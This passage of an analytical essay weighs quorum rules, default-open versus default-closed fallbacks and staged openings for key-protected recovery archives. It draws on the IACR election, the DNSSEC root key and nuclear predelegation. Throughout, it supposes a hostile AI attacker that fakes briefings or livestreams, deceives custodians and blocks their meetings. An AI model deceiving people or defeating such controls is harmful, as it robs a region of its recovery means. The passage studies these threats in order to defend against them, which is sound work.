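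The chance of an outage in a real emergency may be far higher than 10%, since an attack bad enough to require the archive would probably disrupt communications too. If it is 50%, a quorum of four can be reached only 55% of the time and a quorum of three 67% of the time.

### The cryptographers who could not count their votes

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a body of expert cryptographers, had to cancel an election because it had required every key holder to take part. Members voted using Helios, an open-source system that encrypts ballots, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Three members of the election committee served as trustees, each with a secret key, and nobody could read the result until all three had used theirs.

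Two of the three trustees did, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that obtaining the result was technically impossible, in an announcement reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025). On 21 November it restarted the election with the same candidates and voters, planning to finish on 20 December. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election* reports that Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The new vote would need only two of the three keys, and the trustees would have written procedures to follow.

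The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes together. According to heise online's *WTF*, it seems to have considered such collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. It had no substitute for a lost key, although it did plan for absences from board meetings. Minutes from IACR (2025) show that five members, including Yung, held proxies for absent colleagues at a meeting on 9 October.

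Moving from three of three to two of three gave up the protection the old rule was meant to provide. Commenters on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) pointed this out, and one suggested three of five instead. The arithmetic supports that suggestion. Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of losing the key and a 5% chance of being willing to collude. With three of three, the chance of a lockout is 14% and the chance of successful collusion is about 0.01%. With two of three, both are 0.7%. Adding two trustees and requiring three of five lowers both to 0.1%.

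The mistake delayed the association's result by only about a month because its members could vote again. A region that lost the key to its archive would have to get a copy of the files from another site, which might be impossible after an AI attack.

### When a quorum protects less than it seems to

*REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of how real elections use key holders, describes the all-keys design as even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one of several keys is enough to make it fail. It also offers a simple fix, in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then holds two of the three keys, so any two trustees together hold all three.

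Copies of keys can also defeat the purpose of a quorum. Benaloh and colleagues point out that the public will blame the organisers if a volunteer loses a key, so the organisers have a reason to keep copies of them all. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees' devices needed their fingerprints to work, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives containing the same keys. If an archive had seven custodians but kept copies of all their keys in one safe, whoever controlled the safe could open the archive alone.

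The custodians also need a safe way to create the key, because if one person generates it and hands out the shares, that person may keep the whole key. Cryptographers have protocols for creating a shared key that nobody ever sees in full, but some contain mistakes. Benaloh and colleagues show that in one published protocol, when all three trustees' shares are required, two dishonest trustees can choose a key that one of them already knows and still pass all of the honest trustee's checks.

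The trustees also need to exercise judgment. According to Benaloh and colleagues, they often have little expertise, use identical software from one supplier, and press the buttons they are told to. Four approvals from trustees who just follow instructions add almost no protection against a false briefing.

Finally, a quorum that relies on encryption fails if an attacker can break the encryption. Shamir's method of splitting a key is safe however much computing power an attacker has. But ElGamal, the public-key scheme that most verifiable election systems use, depends on a mathematical problem, and an attacker who could solve it could calculate the secret key without any trustees. The weaknesses that AI companies have found but not fully disclosed may affect ElGamal, and Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement on them named no algorithms. Archive builders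 can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a design with no public key to attack. They can encrypt the files with a single secret key, using a cipher such as AES-256, and split that key by Shamir's method.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for majority decisions in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is right, and each member independently has the same chance of choosing correctly. If that chance is more than half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member has a 70% chance, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 87% in a group of seven and 90% in a group of nine.

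The theorem also implies that if p is less than half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. Seven people who are each right 40% of the time will reach the right majority decision only 29% of the time. A skilled deceiver could make a typical custodian more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger committee would then help the attacker.

When the custodians judge well and independently, a larger group can make a quorum easier to reach and a successful deception less likely. With the original figures of 0.8 and 0.05, a quorum of five out of nine can be reached 98.0% of the time, and the chance that at least five custodians are deceived is 0.003%. Both figures are better than those for four out of seven. But a small region may have trouble finding two more qualified people, and adding them gives no extra protection if all nine read the same false briefing.

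Condorcet's result treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are for an archive. It also assumes that people vote for what their own evidence suggests.

### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead juries to convict more innocent defendants if jurors think strategically about when their votes matter. Many people expect unanimous juries to convict fewer innocent defendants but acquit more guilty ones.

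Under a unanimity rule, a juror whose own evidence suggests that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. If the others are voting according to their evidence, they must all have seen signs of guilt. One sign of innocence is weak against so many signs of guilt, so the juror should vote to convict. Every other juror can reason the same way.

If they all ignored their own evidence, though, their votes would contain no information, and each juror would have a reason to vote honestly again. In the stable outcome, jurors who see signs of innocence sometimes vote to convict and sometimes vote to acquit. If there are nine jurors, each of whom sees evidence that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, those who see signs of innocence vote to convict 77% of the time.

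| Rule and behaviour | Innocent person convicted | Guilty person acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, honest voting | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Unanimity, honest voting | 0.002% | 96.0% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 20.0% | 48.0% |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule produces more wrong verdicts than a majority rule, for both innocent and guilty defendants. A larger jury can make this worse. In this example, the chance of convicting an innocent person rises from 14% with three jurors to 20% with nine.

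For custodians, opening the archive corresponds to a conviction. A custodian who doubts the alarm might still approve, thinking that six colleagues are unlikely to agree without good reason. The temptation is stronger if the group considers a missed opening much worse than an unneeded one, as in the example where the harms are 90 and 10.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The jurors all want the same outcome, and each has some private evidence.
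- They vote once, at the same time, without sharing their evidence first.
- A single vote against conviction means acquittal, not a new trial.
- They work out what the others' votes would imply, and expect the others to do so too.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), a reply to *Convicting the Innocent*, adds mistrials and communication to the model and finds conditions in which honest voting is stable and unanimity does better than any other rule. The possibility of a mistrial helps because a juror's vote also matters when everyone else votes to acquit, which gives the juror a reason to take signs of innocence seriously. Custodians could get some of this benefit by treating a failed vote as a request for another test rather than a final refusal. Talking may help less than it seems, as Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not appear to promote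 discussion as well as some people had thought.

### What people do in experiments

Volunteers vote strategically less often than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that experimental juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and also found strategic voting, but generally less than predicted.

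*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports the most useful experiment for custodians, which tested 864 people in groups of nine. A computer secretly chose a blue jar or a red jar, and each person saw one ball from it. In the main version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. The group then voted on which jar it was, and everybody earned more if the group was right. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it, so choosing blue was like opening an archive.

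Groups were wrong 38.3% of the time under unanimity and 12.3% under majority rule. People who saw a red ball voted for blue 53% of the time, compared with the predicted 77%. Enough of them voted honestly that groups very rarely chose blue wrongly. But in a simulation based on the players' behaviour, the group correctly chose blue only 4% of the time when five of the nine balls were blue.

The main danger of requiring unanimity, then, is probably that the archive stays closed when it should open. People do tend to vote strategically, but these experiments give little reason to expect that this would cause many wrongful openings. The figures themselves do not carry over to an emergency, because the players had only a few euros at stake, no attacker was trying to deceive them, and everyone was easy to reach.

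### Veto rights

A veto lets one custodian block an opening that the others support. Bouton and colleagues tested a rule under which blue won if it had a majority and nobody vetoed it. Groups made mistakes 12.7% of the time, about as often as under majority rule and a third as often as under unanimity. Players who had doubts about blue could vote red without vetoing it, and they used the veto in less than 2% of votes.

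The veto was valuable when one person could have decisive evidence. In another version of the game, a red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one, and groups were wrong 29.3% of the time under majority rule, 13.3% with a veto and 10.0% under unanimity. A custodian might likewise know something that outweighs six honest opinions, for example that the alarming data came from a drill.

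But a veto gives an attacker an easy way to keep an archive shut. If each of the seven custodians has a 5% chance of being corrupted, there is a 30% chance that at least one is corrupt. A temporary veto would be better. A custodian who objects would have to write down the reason and name a test that could settle the matter. The objection would delay the vote for, say, 24 hours, and a second objection could not extend the delay.

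The labels on the ballot also matter. Bouton and colleagues tested a mathematically identical version of the veto rule in which the button marked "red" blocked the decision and a player with milder doubts had to press "abstain". The new labels significantly affected the results. A custodian's plain "no" should therefore count only as withholding approval, and a veto should have its own clearly marked box.

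### Quotas for different groups

A quota requires some of the approvals to come from particular groups. In the group suggested earlier, a quorum of four could be met by the utility engineer and three technical experts, who could then open the archive without the official or the two independent members. If there is a 2% chance that one faked technical reading deceives all four, the chance of a wrongful opening is at least 2%.

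Requiring one of the approvals to come from an independent member would reduce this risk to about 0.2%, as long as the independent members use different evidence. The chance of reaching enough people would fall from 96.7% to 93.7%. Raising the quorum to five instead would reduce the risk only to about 0.3%, and the chance of reaching enough people would fall to 85.2%. In this example, requiring an independent approval is better in both respects than raising the quorum.

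Requiring approvals from a very small group is dangerous because one missing person can stop the custodians from acting. If the official had to be one of the four approvers, the custodians could act only 79% of the time. If both independent members had to approve, they could act only 64% of the time.

### Alternates and abstentions

An alternate is a trained substitute who can act if the regular custodian cannot. If each of the seven custodians has an alternate who can be reached with probability 0.8, independently of the regular custodian, the chance of filling a given seat rises to 96%. The chance of assembling a quorum is then 99.99% for a quorum of four and 99.8% for a quorum of five.

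Alternates also give the attacker more people to deceive. In the worst case, where deceiving either member of a pair is enough, the chance of a wrongful opening with a quorum of four rises from 0.02% to 0.25%. With a quorum of five, it is about 0.016%. Requiring five of seven with alternates is therefore slightly safer than requiring four of seven without them, and the quorum is much easier to assemble. Alternates help only if an outage is unlikely to cut off both members of a pair, so the two should live in different places.

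The two members of a pair can hold copies of the same key share, so that together they count as one approval. Benaloh and colleagues describe protocols that issue new shares of the same key when somebody leaves. An old share cannot be combined with the new ones, though a full quorum of old shares would still recover the key. Proxies like those used at the IACR board meeting are a poor substitute, because a custodian who held three others' proxies could open the archive alone.

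The rule must also cover abstentions and absences. If it requires four approvals from seven custodians, the threshold stays at four when someone abstains or stays away. If it instead requires a majority of those present, three custodians could open the archive when only five attend. An attacker could then reduce the number of people it must deceive by preventing others from travelling.

### A lower quorum for closing

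Stopping an opening should require fewer approvals than starting one, because a short pause usually does less harm than letting an attacker into the archive. The keepers of the internet's root key also vary the number by task, requiring three of seven for routine signing and five of seven for recovering a backup.

If two of the seven custodians can order a pause, enough of them can be reached 99.96% of the time. There is a 4.4% chance that two or more are corrupt, so an attacker might use the power to interrupt a real recovery. If one custodian could order a pause, the chance that an attacker could do so would be 30%. To limit the damage, a pause could end after 24 hours unless four custodians vote to extend it.

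Closing the archive does not make its contents secret again, and it could cut engineers off from the archive halfway through repairing a waterworks. The rule should therefore let them finish any step that would be unsafe to interrupt.

### A procedure for choosing k

Custodians can choose k, the number of approvals, as follows:

1. For each custodian, estimate the chance of reaching that person during an outage as well as on an ordinary day. Unannounced calls give better figures than asking people how available they are.
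2. Estimate how likely an attacker is to deceive each custodian separately, and how likely it is to deceive all of them at once.
3. For each k, calculate the chance that too few custodians can be reached (the failure rate, F) and the chance that enough are deceived to open the archive (the wrongful-opening rate, W).
4. Calculate the expected loss, qMF + (1 − q)EW, where q is the probability that the need is real when the custodians are asked to vote, M is the harm from a missed opening and E is the harm from an unneeded one.
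5. Repeat the calculation with less favourable guesses, and prefer a k that does reasonably well in all of them.
6. Add alternates and quotas, and calculate again before raising k.

With M at 90, E at 10 and the shared outage and false briefing included, the expected losses for the seven custodians are:

| Quorum | Need is real with probability 20% | Need is real with probability 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
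| 2 of 7 | **1.11** | 0.64 |
| 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| 4 of 7 | 2.27 | **0.21** |
| 5 of 7 | 4.31 | 0.22 |
| 6 of 7 | 8.81 | 0.24 |
| 7 of 7 | 14.76 | 0.27 |

If custodians vote only after a failed rebuild test, the first column is probably the better guide, and it supports a low quorum. But its figures are based on an attacker having only a 5% chance of deceiving each custodian separately. If a persuasive AI could raise that chance to 20%, the expected loss would be 4.08 for a quorum of two, 2.56 for three, 2.53 for four and 4.34 for five.

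Requiring four of seven approvals is therefore reasonable for custodians who take the threat of deception seriously, and three of seven for those who worry more about being cut off. Requiring five makes sense only with alternates. The case for a lower number is stronger if a second region must also agree, because both groups have to assemble. Without a shared outage, both regions can assemble a quorum 93% of the time if each needs four of seven, compared with 73% if each needs five.

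## What happens when the custodians cannot meet

If a decision requires four of the seven custodians and only two can reach the vault, the group cannot decide. Illness or a flood might keep the others away, or an attacker might cancel trains, block calls or send each custodian to a different meeting place. The rule's default then determines what happens next and what an attacker gains by keeping the custodians apart.

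### The two defaults

Under a default-closed rule, the archive stays shut until enough custodians approve. An attacker that has already ruined a region's computers can prolong the damage without deceiving anyone, by stopping four of the seven custodians from travelling. In the illustrative figures used so far, the region then loses 90.

Under a default-open rule, the archive opens at the deadline, which is fourteen days in the ten-site example. An attacker that wants to see the contents can now get the archive opened by stopping the same four people, and no longer has to fake an emergency. The region loses 10, or perhaps more because the attacker knows the date and can prepare for it.

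The better default depends on the probability that the region needs its archive, given that the custodians have failed to meet. By the earlier threshold, opening is better if that probability is above 10%. The custodians have to estimate it before the emergency, since they won't be able to discuss it later.

A default-open rule also needs people to carry it out. If the vault unlocked automatically at the deadline, anyone could get in, and files that need four key shares to decrypt would still be encrypted. The rule should give named people the authority and the means to open the archive after the deadline, although they could then use those means early.

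### Silence as evidence

The custodians' failure to meet is evidence that the emergency is real. Suppose the chance of a real compromise is 5%. If the compromise is real, there is a 50% chance that the custodians will fail to meet for 14 days, and if it isn't, the chance is 1%. Out of 10,000 cases, 500 are real compromises, and the custodians fail to meet in 250 of them. They also fail to meet in 95 of the other 9,500. So 250 of the 345 failures come from real compromises, and a failure to meet raises the probability of a real compromise from 5% to 72%.

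At 72%, the average loss is about 65 from staying shut and 3 from opening. This is a strong argument for default-open only if custodians almost never fail to meet when there is no real compromise.

An attacker can make that assumption false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker will block the meeting in a region that doesn't need its archive. The custodians then fail to meet in about 1,036 of the 9,500 cases without a real compromise, so the probability of a real compromise after a failed meeting is only 250 out of 1,286, or 19%.

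| Chance that an attacker blocks an unneeded meeting | Probability of real compromise after 14 days of silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 23% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% |

At 23%, silence is no longer enough reason to open the archive, and at 50% it provides no evidence. A rule that opens the archive by default makes these higher figures more likely because it gives the attacker a reason to block the meeting.

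A rule that opens the archive when the custodians cannot meet also gives an attacker that has really compromised a region a reason to let them meet, since they might still vote to keep it shut. If that lowers the chance that they cannot meet from 50% to 20% in a real compromise, while the chance in other cases is 50%, then their failure to meet reduces the probability of a real compromise from 5% to about 2%. Their failure to meet would then be weak evidence that the region does not need its archive.

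Silence can also have innocent causes. The chance that they prevent contact might be 1% in an ordinary fortnight but 30% during a flood, and silence would then raise the probability of an attack only to about 8%. Custodians can make silence more informative by making it harder to cause. They could live in different towns and set out on a fixed day for an agreed meeting place, without waiting for a call. An attacker would then have to stop people on several roads, which is harder than cutting off their telephones.

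### The internet's root key

The best-documented procedure for missing key holders comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which let computers check that the addresses are authentic, and all the signatures depend on one root key. IANA, a part of the internet organisation ICANN, keeps copies of the key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

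Every three months, people from around the world meet at one of the sites to sign the next set of keys for everyday use. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds the root key. The officers must be independent of ICANN and of Verisign, the company that does the everyday signing. Each has a physical key to a safe deposit box containing a smart card. The policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344, so security depends on controlling who can reach the cards and watching what those people do.

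Seven other people, the recovery key share holders, must prove once a year that they still have their shares. If the devices fail, five of them must combine their shares to restore the root key from a backup.

Each signature lasts for at most 21 days, so the officers prepare a series of them in advance. If the supply runs out, computers that check signatures will start rejecting genuine answers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) explains what staff should do if too few officers can attend:

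1. Choose another date, if there is time before the signatures expire.
2. If there isn't, ask the officers to send their physical keys in tamper-evident packaging, if circumstances allow.
3. Film the event and produce signed statements about it. Drill open the safe deposit boxes if the physical keys aren't available, and then sign.
4. Hold an extra ceremony once enough officers can attend, and give them new keys to the boxes.

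In effect, the root key has a default-open rule for routine signing, because staff can drill through the locks that enforce the three-of-seven quorum. Drilling can't bypass the five-of-seven quorum, which depends on mathematics. Staff create a temporary new root key if the existing one is lost and the share holders are unavailable, or if neither site is usable.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers a lost or compromised key, including one whose algorithm has been broken. Staff must be able to publish an interim key within 48 hours and hold a ceremony for a permanent one within 90 days. They would discover a lost key at the next ceremony at the latest, when at least 33 days of signatures would remain. Servers that check signatures would stop working without the new key, and their operators must have at least 30 days' notice to install it, which leaves only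 three days to spare.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

Both the drill and the postal plan were used in 2020. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to replace the lock on a safe and found that the safe would not open. Davies, who runs the part of ICANN that looks after the key, writes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the officers, explains that three officers, the minimum, could stay for the extra days. They held the ceremony on 15 February. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) had already assured users that the delay would not interrupt the service, because there were still signatures in reserve.

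The pandemic was a bigger problem. At the end of March, Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, wrote that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching the normal quorum. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) sets out four options, with conditions for moving from each to the next:

| Option | Move to the next option if |
|---|---|
| Normal ceremony in Virginia on 23 April | The head of IANA's operating company is not highly confident that it can go ahead |
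| Ceremony with the three US-based officers | ICANN's president is not highly confident in it, or it can't happen by 8 May |
| Ceremony with Los Angeles staff and no officers present | It can't happen by 19 June, and ICANN's board agrees to move on |
| Stop signing the root zone | No further option |

ICANN warned that the last option carried a high risk of widespread outages. The plan shows how to lower a quorum over time without leaving every decision to the people who can still meet. As the conditions loosened, the decision to go further passed to someone more senior.

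Myasoedov (2020), writing on a mailing list for DNS operators, objected that using the officers' credentials without them present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN held a staff-only ceremony anyway, but with the officers' cooperation. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), four officers sent their keys in tamper-evident bags, which stayed sealed until the ceremony so the officers could check the bags on a livestream. ICANN's *Conducting a key signing ceremony in the face of COVID-19* reports that only seven people were in the building. They signed enough material for nine months instead of three, so nobody would have to travel again that year.

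These events are good evidence that a planned fallback can work when some people are missing, but much weaker evidence that one would work during an AI attack. Nobody was trying to stop the ceremony, and couriers and video links still worked. During an attack, custodians could not rely on a livestream, because the attacker might be able to fake it.

### A key is easier to replace than an archive

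IANA also replaces the root key when nothing has gone wrong. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that it published the current key on 11 January 2025. The key came into use on 11 October 2026, so operators had 21 months to prepare. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN expects to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. An emergency replacement with 30 days' notice would probably cause far more trouble.

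Still, the root key can tolerate a default-open rule because it can be replaced. If staff misuse the key after drilling the boxes, IANA can revoke it and publish another. IANA needs only a sound device to generate the new key and a way to distribute it, and knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker compromise the new one.

Nobody can replace a recovery archive in 48 hours using computers that may be compromised, and once an attacker has seen its contents, nobody can undo that exposure.

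The threshold for going ahead rises with the harm of doing so unnecessarily. Suppose a missed opening does 90 units of harm in each case. If misusing a replaceable key does 1 unit, the threshold is 1/91, or about 1%, so even weak evidence justifies going ahead. For the archive in the example, where an unneeded opening does 10 units, the threshold is 10%. If the archive is the last one left and an unneeded opening does 60 units, the threshold is 40%.

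The root key also has a known deadline, because everyone can see when the signatures will expire, whereas custodians can only estimate when a hospital's fuel will run out. Davies has raised the idea of storing a standby root key separately, so that one disaster doesn't destroy both. Archive builders could do the equivalent by varying the contents between sites, as suggested earlier.

### Nuclear orders without a leader

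Governments with nuclear weapons face a harder version of this problem, because an enemy's first strike might kill the people who give the orders. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call part of it the "always-never dilemma". Leaders want the weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. Measures that help with one goal often hinder the other. An archive's custodians could likewise fail to open it when it is needed, or open it too early.

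The United States dealt with this partly through predelegation, in which the president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) made public the first documentary proof. Burr (2001) published the instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. They covered cases such as a nuclear attack on the United States when nobody could reach the president, and the authority lasted only until contact was possible again. President Eisenhower tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

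Parts of the instructions remain secret, and there is no public record of whether any predelegation exists today. Feaver and Geers write that the government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of it in 1976. They also describe an older plan, Project Furtherance, which shows how badly a default response can fit the emergency that triggers it. If the president was dead or missing, the plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against only one of the two countries, and only with conventional weapons if the attack was conventional.

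Each new British prime minister writes letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, who keep them locked away and open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. The practice is well established, but the contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. Accounts of the choices usually include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and joining an allied navy. The full list of checks on whether Britain still exists is not public, but the historian Peter Hennessy reported that one was whether BBC Radio 4 was on the air. If that report is right, a commander would treat the station's silence as evidence that Britain had been destroyed, though presumably not on its own.

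In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, whose command rockets could broadcast launch orders to other missiles while in flight. There is little doubt that it existed, but people disagree about how automatic it was. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, said that a small crew in a bunker would decide whether to launch, but only if leaders had switched the system on, contact with them was lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Other accounts describe a system that could retaliate without people, and Feaver and Geers mention Dead Hand as an example of automatic retaliation. Russian officers have said that Perimeter still operates, but its present rules are unknown.

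If Yarynich was right, losing contact gave the crew authority to act, while the sensors provided separate evidence of an attack. An archive rule could likewise let custodians act when contact is lost and rely on separate evidence that an attack has happened. The comparison applies only to the design, because no government has ever used these arrangements in a nuclear war. They also exist partly to deter attacks, which is not the purpose of an archive.

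### Rules between open and closed

**A timer that custodians must renew** gives other people the authority to open the archive if the custodians miss a monthly sign-in. If each renewal has a 0.5% chance of failing for an innocent reason, such as forgetfulness, one site has a 45% chance of at least one failure in ten years, and at least one of ten sites will almost certainly have one. Requiring two missed months in a row would cut the chance for one site to about 0.3%, if the failures were independent. A safer version would start the timer only after a failed rebuild test. IANA's yearly check on the people who hold its key shares is a better model for peacetime, because it shows who needs replacing without giving anyone new access.

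**A quorum that falls with time** might start at four of seven custodians and drop to three after 14 days and two after 21. If each custodian has a 30% chance of being reachable during an outage, the chance of gathering a quorum rises from 13% to 35% and then to 67%. However, an attacker that can delay the meeting for three weeks has to deceive only two custodians instead of four. If each has a 5% chance of being deceived, the chance that the attacker can deceive a quorum rises from 0.02% to 0.4% and then to 4.4%.

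After somebody has split the key, Shamir's method also can't lower the number of shares needed to recover it. The builders could create nine shares instead of seven, still requiring four, and lock the extra two in a safe with a timer. Once the safe opened, two custodians would be enough. A thief who broke into the safe early would also need only two more shares.

**Named successors** take over when a custodian is dead or missing, while alternates only fill in temporarily. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of the president's legal successors would be ready to manage a nuclear war, so custodians' successors should take part in drills. They also warn that there could be "multiple presidents" if contact with a leader is restored and then lost again. At an archive, one group might vote to open while another, believing itself in charge, orders the site to stay shut. The rule could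 prevent this by letting a returning custodian join the next vote but not overturn one that has started.

**Authority delegated in advance** suits a region that normally needs another region's approval but has lost contact with everyone. The partner region could leave its part of the key in a sealed, numbered bag at the vault, for the local custodians to use if they can't reach the partner for 14 days. The partner's engineers would inspect the seal every year, which would show whether somebody had opened the bag but wouldn't prevent it. Feaver and Geers see the same weakness in predelegation, because commanders can act alone only if they have everything they need to give a valid order, and people further down the chain then can't tell an unauthorised order from a proper one.

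Delegation can also come too soon. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that giving lower commanders nuclear authority early in a crisis endangers stability. Documents from the National Security Archive show that presidents allowed almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. Feaver and Geers also find the case for predelegation stronger for defensive weapons, partly because a mistake might do less harm. Custodians could freely delegate the power to inspect a vault or move its guards, but delegate the power to open it only under narrow conditions.

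For the ten-site example, a reasonable rule would keep the archive shut by default until a rebuild test failed, which would start the 14-day clock. If four custodians could not meet in that time and messengers sent by road could not reach the partner region, any three custodians could open their own site, using a spare share from a timed safe. Their authority would end if a fourth custodian arrived or the partner answered before they began opening it.

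Under this rule, the custodians' silence changes who may decide, and the rebuild test shows whether the region needs the archive. Even if each team fails 20% of the time for ordinary reasons, a failed test would raise the probability of real compromise from 5% to as much as 34%. That is well above the 10% threshold, even if the silence is given no weight as evidence because an attacker may have caused it. An attacker that blocked the meeting would still have to make the rebuild test fail to get the archive opened.

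If too few people could travel to run the test, the rule would keep the archive shut, even in regions that badly needed it. The custodians could add a second, later deadline, such as 60 days, after which any two of them could open the archive without a test, but the attacker would then know exactly how long it had to keep people apart. A region that can manage for a long time without computers could omit the second deadline, but one whose water supply would fail within weeks would need it much sooner than 60 days.

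## Opening an archive in stages

Under the rules described so far, a single decision makes everything in the vault available. In a staged opening, custodians release the contents in steps, each with its own trigger condition and approval. They can take the first step on weak evidence because it releases very little, and what they learn from it helps them decide whether to continue.

Engineers already restore some damaged networks this way. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to an organisation's computers. If an attack ruins it everywhere, Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* tells engineers to restore one server in each part of the network from a backup, with its network cable unplugged, and to try another backup if that one already contains the damage. They then link the restored servers on an isolated network, test them, connect them to the working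 network and make new backups before restoring the other servers. The procedure assumes sound hardware and at least one clean backup, and it does not hide the backup's contents from the attacker. Custodians can follow the same order but need to be more careful at each step.

### Four steps and their thresholds

For the ten-site example, the steps might look like this (the figures are illustrative). E is the extra harm from taking a step the region doesn't need, and M is the harm from refusing one it does need. As before, custodians should take a step if the probability that the region needs it is above E / (E + M).

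| Step | E | M | Go ahead above | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release printed reference values and test equipment | 1 | 49 | 2% | 2 of 7 |
| 2. Open one copy in an isolated room | 5 | 45 | 10% | 3 of 7 |
| 3. Rebuild a small trusted set of machines | 18 | 42 | 30% | 4 of 7 |
| 4. Supply other sites | 60 | 40 | 60% | 4 of 7, and a second region |

M is lower than the 90 units in earlier examples because custodians who refuse one step can vote again a few days later. M falls a little at each step because earlier steps have already done some good. E rises much faster because each step lets the attacker learn more. If the custodians had to release everything at once, E would be 60 and M 49, and the threshold would be 55%. They would then release nothing if the probability after an alarm were 9%, but with stages they can take step 1.

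The number of approvals rises with E. If an attacker has to deceive each custodian separately, the average harm from deception is below 0.05 units at every step, based on the earlier figures. A false briefing could still convince all seven custodians, so people from a second region must examine the evidence themselves before approving step 4.

**Step 1** gives engineers more to test with. The rebuild test already relies on a few paper records kept outside the archive, and this step adds printed fingerprints for much more of the region's ordinary software and firmware, along with chip readers and some old isolated computers. NIST, the US standards agency, also keeps original software on shelves, and its *National Software Reference Library (NSRL) Reference Data Set (RDS)* contains fingerprints that investigators can compare with the files on a seized computer. Some of these fingerprints belong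 to programs that people may consider malicious, so a match shows only that a file is known. An archive's list should mark which files its builders checked.

The list could also help the attacker. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of a public program, so a list that covered only the archive's software would reveal which versions the vault holds. The builders should include fingerprints from dozens of other systems too. Before step 2, the custodians need to know whether machines from several makers fail the comparison, and whether an ordinary update could explain the failures. If the machines pass, the engineers return the equipment but should replace any reader that touched a suspect machine.

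**Step 2** takes place in a room with no network connection or radio equipment. Engineers check one set of discs against the printed list, copy them and put the originals back. They use the archive's compiler to rebuild software that the region already runs, then compare the result with the installed copies. Only handwritten notes leave the room. The attacker may still learn who the custodians are and where the vault is by watching them travel. Before going further, the engineers must know that the discs are good, that the machines start, and that the installed software differs from the rebuilt version. If a disc doesn't match the list, they reseal it and try a second copy. If the installed software is sound, they reseal everything.

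In **Step 3**, engineers put a few of the site's 30 computers to work. They might prepare six, wire them only to one another, and use them to run a pumping station that they have cut off from the old network. The attacker could notice that the pumps are working again, so the six machines are at risk. Engineers compare the machines' contents with the record every day for two weeks. They could also connect a seventh computer, with none of the archive's software on it, to the old network and later read its firmware with a separate device. A change in the firmware would show that the attacker is still active, but finding no change would be weak evidence that it has gone, since a patient attacker might leave the machine alone.

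If any of the six changes unexpectedly, the engineers should disconnect them all as soon as the pumps are safe to run by hand, and go back to step 2. NIST's guide to recovering from cyber attacks says recovery will occasionally involve a step backward. It also advises investigators to learn roughly what the attacker wants, and to understand with high confidence how it keeps its access, before recovery starts in earnest. With a hostile AI, custodians may be unable to meet that standard before step 2, but they should try to meet it before step 4.

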